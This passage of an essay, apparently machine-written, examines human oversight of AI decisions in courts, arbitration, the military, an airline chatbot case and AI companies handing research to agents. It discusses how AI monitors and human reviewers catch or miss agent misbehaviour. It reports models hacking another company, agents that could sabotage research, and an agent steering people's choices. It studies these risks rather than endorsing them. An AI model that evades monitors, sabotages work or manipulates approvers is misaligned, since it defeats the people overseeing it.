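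Green finds this contradictory. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no point in showing a judge a score that may never change one. The contradiction is clearest in the court's reason for upholding this particular sentence. The general rule is easier to defend, because a score can change the result in a close case without determining it alone. But a judge may not be able to tell how much the score influenced her, and an appeal court can rely only on her account.

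Guidance to judges mostly relies on personal responsibility. Judges in England and Wales may use AI for tasks such as summarizing text, but their official guidance, first issued in 2023, makes them responsible for everything produced in their name and advises against using AI for legal analysis. A judge's name on a ruling does not guarantee that it was properly checked. In 2025, two US federal judges each withdrew an order containing serious errors that a member of his staff had used an AI tool to help draft. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

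Private arbitration has gone further, since the parties can agree on their own procedure. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents without a hearing. The system assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body in London, advises arbitrators not to give up their decision-making powers to AI. French law lets only a natural person serve as arbitrator in domestic cases. Even under a rule like the French one, the person who signs the award could read only the AI's draft and not the contract and the invoices, and a well-written draft makes that tempting.

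In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether GPT-4o decides cases as judges do. They gave it a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the appeal varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

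The result doesn't show whether the judges or the model decided better. People who think appeal judges should apply the law regardless of their feelings about the defendant will prefer the model's pattern, and may ask what a right to a human judge protects, while those who think experienced judges know when a rule gives an unjust result will prefer the judges' pattern. Sympathy also has a more legitimate place in sentencing, where the law often allows for mercy, than in interpreting a treaty. One simulated case and a model from 2024 can't establish how current systems would decide real cases. But the experiment suggests that requiring a human judge can change the outcome, as well as who signs the decision, if the judge forms her own view before seeing a draft.

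### The use of force

Military rules have to cover decisions made in much less time. A system with a human "in the loop" needs a person's approval before it continues, while one with a human "on the loop" continues unless a supervisor intervenes. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that neither arrangement ensures control. The person may understand the system poorly, have no chance to intervene at the step that matters, act too slowly, or trust the machine too much.

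Campaigners therefore began to ask for "meaningful human control" of weapons in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely in 2018, with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

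On this account, control doesn't require a human decision about every shot. A ship's captain could satisfy both conditions by switching on a gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles, if the ship is far from civilian traffic and the captain knows exactly what the gun will fire at. An officer who approves each target on a screen without knowing how the system found it could fail the second condition. But the account doesn't set a threshold for how much the captain has to understand, so two governments could accept it and still disagree about the same weapon.

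US policy also leaves this point open. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target, and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that AI agents could make such judgment ineffective even if an officer approves each target. Suppose a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks an agent to find out which one. The agent decides which sensors to use, which to trust when they conflict, and whether blue fabric seen on three cameras matches the hostage's clothes. By the time the commander receives a probable answer with reasons, the agent has made most of the judgments an attack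 would depend on.

Davidovic concludes that, under current and foreseeable conditions, militaries can't justifiably use agents built on language models to combine battlefield data or manage battles where lives are at stake. She acknowledges it is unclear how far such uses have gone, but quotes a January 2026 US strategy that calls for agents in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

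Commanders have always depended on staff to decide which reports to believe, so distance from the raw data can't be the whole problem. But human analysts' choices are also human judgments, and the commander can question the analysts about them. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest where an AI agent replaces the analysts as well, and weaker where analysts still examine the evidence before it reaches the commander.

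In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a contract dispute over how much human judgment to require. Anthropic had agreed to supply its Claude models but refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged this in court. Anthropic said it objected to autonomous weapons because current models aren't reliable enough for them, which is an argument for waiting rather than for a permanent ban. The debate focused on the distinction between fully autonomous weapons and weapons under human control, which The Straits Times describes as only seemingly binary. A contract that banned fully autonomous weapons would still allow a system in which an officer has two seconds to approve each target.

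International talks haven't settled the matter either. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Davidovic reports that the group's proposals, like those from separate summits on military AI, call for "context-appropriate" human judgment and control. The group was supposed to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year, but by the autumn there was none. Because a single country can block consensus, the process favors wording that each country can interpret in its own way.

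### Responsibility without a human decision

Where the main concern is that somebody must answer for a mistake, the law doesn't need a human in each decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline didn't give the reduction after travel, as another page of its website explained, so it refused to pay and tried to blame the chatbot.

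The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

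No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, so no employee could become a moral crumple zone. The airline, which had chosen the chatbot and could improve it, paid for the error. If it had employed someone to approve 2,000 chatbot answers a day, Moffatt would probably have received the same wrong answer, and a manager might have blamed that employee.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. A payment of C$812 gives a large airline little reason to change unless many customers bring claims. Still, for fares, refunds and other decisions where money can repair the harm, holding the institution liable can protect people better than having a person sign off on each decision.

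### What turns approval into judgment

When a decision needs a person, a rule has to secure the conditions under which that person can judge. The Straits Times reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Suppose five engineers each submit eight such changes a day, and the senior engineer has two hours to review them. She is competent to find errors, can open and run the code, and can refuse a change, but she has only three minutes for each one. For anything complicated, her sign-off would be a formality until the company gave her more time or fewer changes.

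The clerk in a case like OQ's may have plenty of time but too little information. If all she sees is a low score from SCHUFA, she can only accept it or guess. To judge the application, she needs other information, such as the applicant's payslips or an explanation of an old debt, and enough experience with loans to know what it means. A training certificate doesn't establish that competence, but an agency can test it with old cases, as in the benefits example.

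An official's power to reject an algorithm's output has to exist in practice as well as in the rules. Green mentions agencies that require written reasons and a supervisor's approval before staff may override an algorithm. This could prevent careless overrides, but a busy official will accept outputs she doubts if accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a form and a meeting. An agency could reduce this pressure by also requiring written reasons for a random sample of acceptances, which would show whether the official had looked at anything besides the output.

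## Whether AI companies keep decisions they could delegate

Companies that build AI agents are freer than a court or a benefits agency to choose how much they delegate, and they have stronger reasons to delegate a lot. They get the newest agents first, and they compete on speed. If these companies can maintain limits on delegation, organizations under less pressure have a good chance of maintaining them too.

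*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) is by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models and the systems that monitor them. The paper separates three kinds of work that a company can pass to agents: execution, such as writing code; review, which includes monitoring how agents behave and checking what they produce; and decision-making, which includes choosing research directions and authorizing a release. "Handoff" is complete, meaning AI research is fully delegated, when agents build their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorizes any of the work.

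### Execution

Agents already do most of the execution. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that the company can trace to Claude, and it is probably a little low because the tracing has gaps and ordinary software generated some of the remaining lines. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share had passed 90% by November.

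Other companies' figures are hard to compare with this one because, as Thubron points out in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, some companies count new code, some shipped code, and some any work that AI assisted. Microsoft's chief executive has given 20% to 30% for some of its projects, while the financial company Chime reported a jump from 29% to 84% in four months.

These numbers show who typed the code, not who decided what it should do. An engineer who asks for a fix, rejects two versions and merges the third has written none of the code but has made the main decisions. In September, Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to showing who decides. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, "AI leads", the AI system does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.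 Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, "AI collaborates", or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic produced these figures from internal records such as Slack messages, and notes that its own models made the ratings. A model could misjudge how much a person contributed, especially if she settled the important points in a conversation nobody wrote down.

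The 26% figure shows that people now leave many of the smaller choices within a task to Claude. Pistillo and colleagues take it to mean that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and decisions about releasing models, but that doesn't follow, because by the definition they give, a person still corrects the agent's course and approves the output at AL4. Elsewhere in the same report, they say that these assessments and decisions remain under human control.

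Pistillo and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn that an average can hide projects with almost no human involvement. Suppose a company has ten research projects with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI could lead two or three tasks in every project, or all the tasks in two projects and six tasks elsewhere, and the average would be 26% in both cases. They therefore want companies to report the level for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads everything.

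thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027. Such forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 51% by February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches about 92%.

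### Review

Anthropic monitors its agents mostly with other AI systems. According to Mint, one monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Another system reviews records of the agents' work afterward and flags roughly 100,000 a week. Further automated review narrows these down, and people receive about 50 of the highest-priority cases.

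Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues infer it. The system flags one to two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a weekly total between

100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million.

If people review 50 of these, the share they review is between

50 / 100 million = 0.00005% and 50 / 50 million = 0.0001%.

People review between one in two million and one in a million transcripts. This estimate is inferred from rounded numbers and covers only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An engineer who reads Claude's code before merging it is also reviewing an agent's work, but she isn't counted in the 50. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions went to people for review.

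Having people review only a tiny share of transcripts can be reasonable, because automated screening can direct them to the ones where their attention is most useful. Suppose that 100 of 100 million transcripts contain serious misconduct. If people read 50 transcripts at random, or 0.00005% of the total, they have about one chance in 20,000 of finding even one of the 100. If a monitor flags 90 of the 100 and ranks them above everything else, people can read the same number of transcripts from the top of the list and find misconduct in all 50.

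In the same example, forty flagged transcripts are waiting for review, and nobody will look at the ten that the monitor missed. To find out how many problems get through, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work, such as a code change that creates a backdoor, and counting how many get past the monitors and human reviewers. If monitors pass 90% of the planted flaws on to people, and people recognize 80% of those, the company catches 72% and misses 28%.

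American regulators already require tests like this in other fields. Airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray displays, and medical laboratories must process samples whose results the people running the test already know. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors by planting failures, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Anthropic has said it didn't extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

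Speed matters as well as accuracy. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours. A sudden rise in flags would cause longer delays. At 50 cases a week, reviewers would need almost two years to clear 5,000 urgent flags. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that companies would assign more people in an emergency, but doubt that this would always be enough.

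### Decisions reserved for people

AI companies have delegated decision-making least. People still set the broad research directions, and senior staff and safety committees still approve major steps. Agents are starting to make smaller decisions about direction. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, for example, agents designed every experiment after people had chosen the problem and the scoring metric.

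Pistillo and colleagues want each company to publish a list of decisions that it will not delegate, however capable its agents become. They suggest decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of agents, pausing development, and retiring a model. The company would also report any time an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Without such a list, an outsider can't tell whether a company has handed over a decision it used to keep.

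AI companies have so far committed to little human control over decisions they could delegate. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human review and approval of "certain decisions", but has not said which ones. Its main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, now gives vetoes over big advances in capability to the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and a trust that oversees the company, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But the company can change the policy at any time, and thezvi reads it as a plan rather than a set of commitments.

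Someone also has to notice when a reserved decision has come up. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. On November 10, the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it has. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest released model probably didn't meet it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Reasonable people can interpret the same evidence differently, and for now Anthropic decides whether its thresholds have been met.

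### Testing the people who approve

A list of decisions reserved for people achieves little if they approve whatever an AI agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86% of people's choices matched the option their agent had secretly been told to favor. Measuring the agent's influence would require knowing how often people would have chosen that option anyway, but the result is a good reason to check whether people simply approve what agents recommend.

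One proposed way to test human approvers is to mix deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and measure how often the approvers reject the flawed ones. For example, a flawed proposal might recommend deploying a model based on a safety test that left out the most dangerous setting. An approver who lets most of these through is probably signing proposals without evaluating them.

The rejection rate for flawed proposals needs to be reported alongside the rate for sound ones, because an approver who refuses everything would score 100%. Suppose two approvers each see 10 flawed proposals and 30 sound ones, and both reject 8 of the flawed ones. If one also rejects 2 of the sound proposals and the other rejects 20, they get the same score, though the first is much better at telling good proposals from bad. Ten flawed proposals are also too few to measure the rate precisely. An approver who rejects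 8 of 10 might have a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

A company that approves a dozen major training runs and releases a year can't add 50 fake proposals to test its approvers without them noticing, and people who suspect a test look harder than usual. It could test them more often on smaller decisions, but someone who judges a $10,000 experiment well may still defer to an agent on a release. A low score is strong evidence of a problem. Because the test covers only flaws its designers can think of, a high score is weaker evidence that the approvers would catch a mistake nobody had foreseen.

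### Whether competition removes the limits

Every step that waits for a person slows a company down. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, a session could finish up to five times faster, though some of the waiting is presumably people leaving sessions open while they are away. By Amdahl's law, each remaining human step also takes up a larger share of the total time as everything around it speeds up. Pistillo and colleagues expect this pressure to push companies toward complete handoff, especially if they believe that an early lead could become permanent.

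*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In this account, as AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after human interests, and those that keep people in charge are outcompeted by those that don't. This can happen without a hostile AI or a decision to give up control, since each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. The changes also reinforce each other, because a company that no longer needs workers can use its profits to influence the laws that protect them.

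One objection is that keeping a few important decisions takes little time. If a company releases a model every 60 days and approval takes one of those days, dropping the approval would save less than 2% of the time. Reading every line of code would take far longer, so competition should lead companies to drop code review long before they drop approval, which fits what they have done so far. But this may change if agents make the other 59 days of work ten times faster, because approval would then take up about 14% of the time.

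Another objection is that companies have their own reasons to keep control. If weak oversight lets an agent sabotage research or attack an outside company, that harms the developer too. This incentive protects best against accidents that happen quickly and visibly, and less against slow damage or harm that falls mostly on the public.

Governments can also require every company to keep the same limits on delegation, such as human approval, so that no company loses ground to its rivals by keeping them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments compete with one another and may come to depend less on their citizens. That answer weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, and Kulveit himself, in his reply to the founders of Mechanize, allows that people may get better at deliberately acting together.

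### Pauses and broken promises in 2026

The clearest case of competition removing a limit came in February, when Anthropic dropped its promise not to train any model unless it could first guarantee adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". This is almost exactly how the theory predicts a limit will fail. In a companion post, thezvi reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, gives a different reason, which is that such specific commitments were a mistake in the first place.

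In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

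Meanwhile, development at Anthropic was speeding up. METR estimated that the company's model scores on a combined benchmark measure had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei published his call while METR was carrying out its assessment. This shows that asking for a slowdown hadn't slowed his own company, but it doesn't make the call insincere, since he was asking for a joint slowdown.

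There is also evidence of restraint. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei's list of costly choices includes delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In these cases, people used their authority to stop or delay something profitable.

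However, OpenAI paused after an attack on another company, so its pause is better evidence that people will act after a visible failure than that they will keep a limit when nothing has gone wrong. It is also weak evidence that a company would accept a long pause, which would cost much more. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads, and that a joint pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. A joint pause would be hard to verify because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

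Checking whether a person still approves each release may be easier. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, so they could examine who approved what, on what evidence, and how long each approval took. They would also need to be able to publish their findings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in METR's assessment that METR considered most informative. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.
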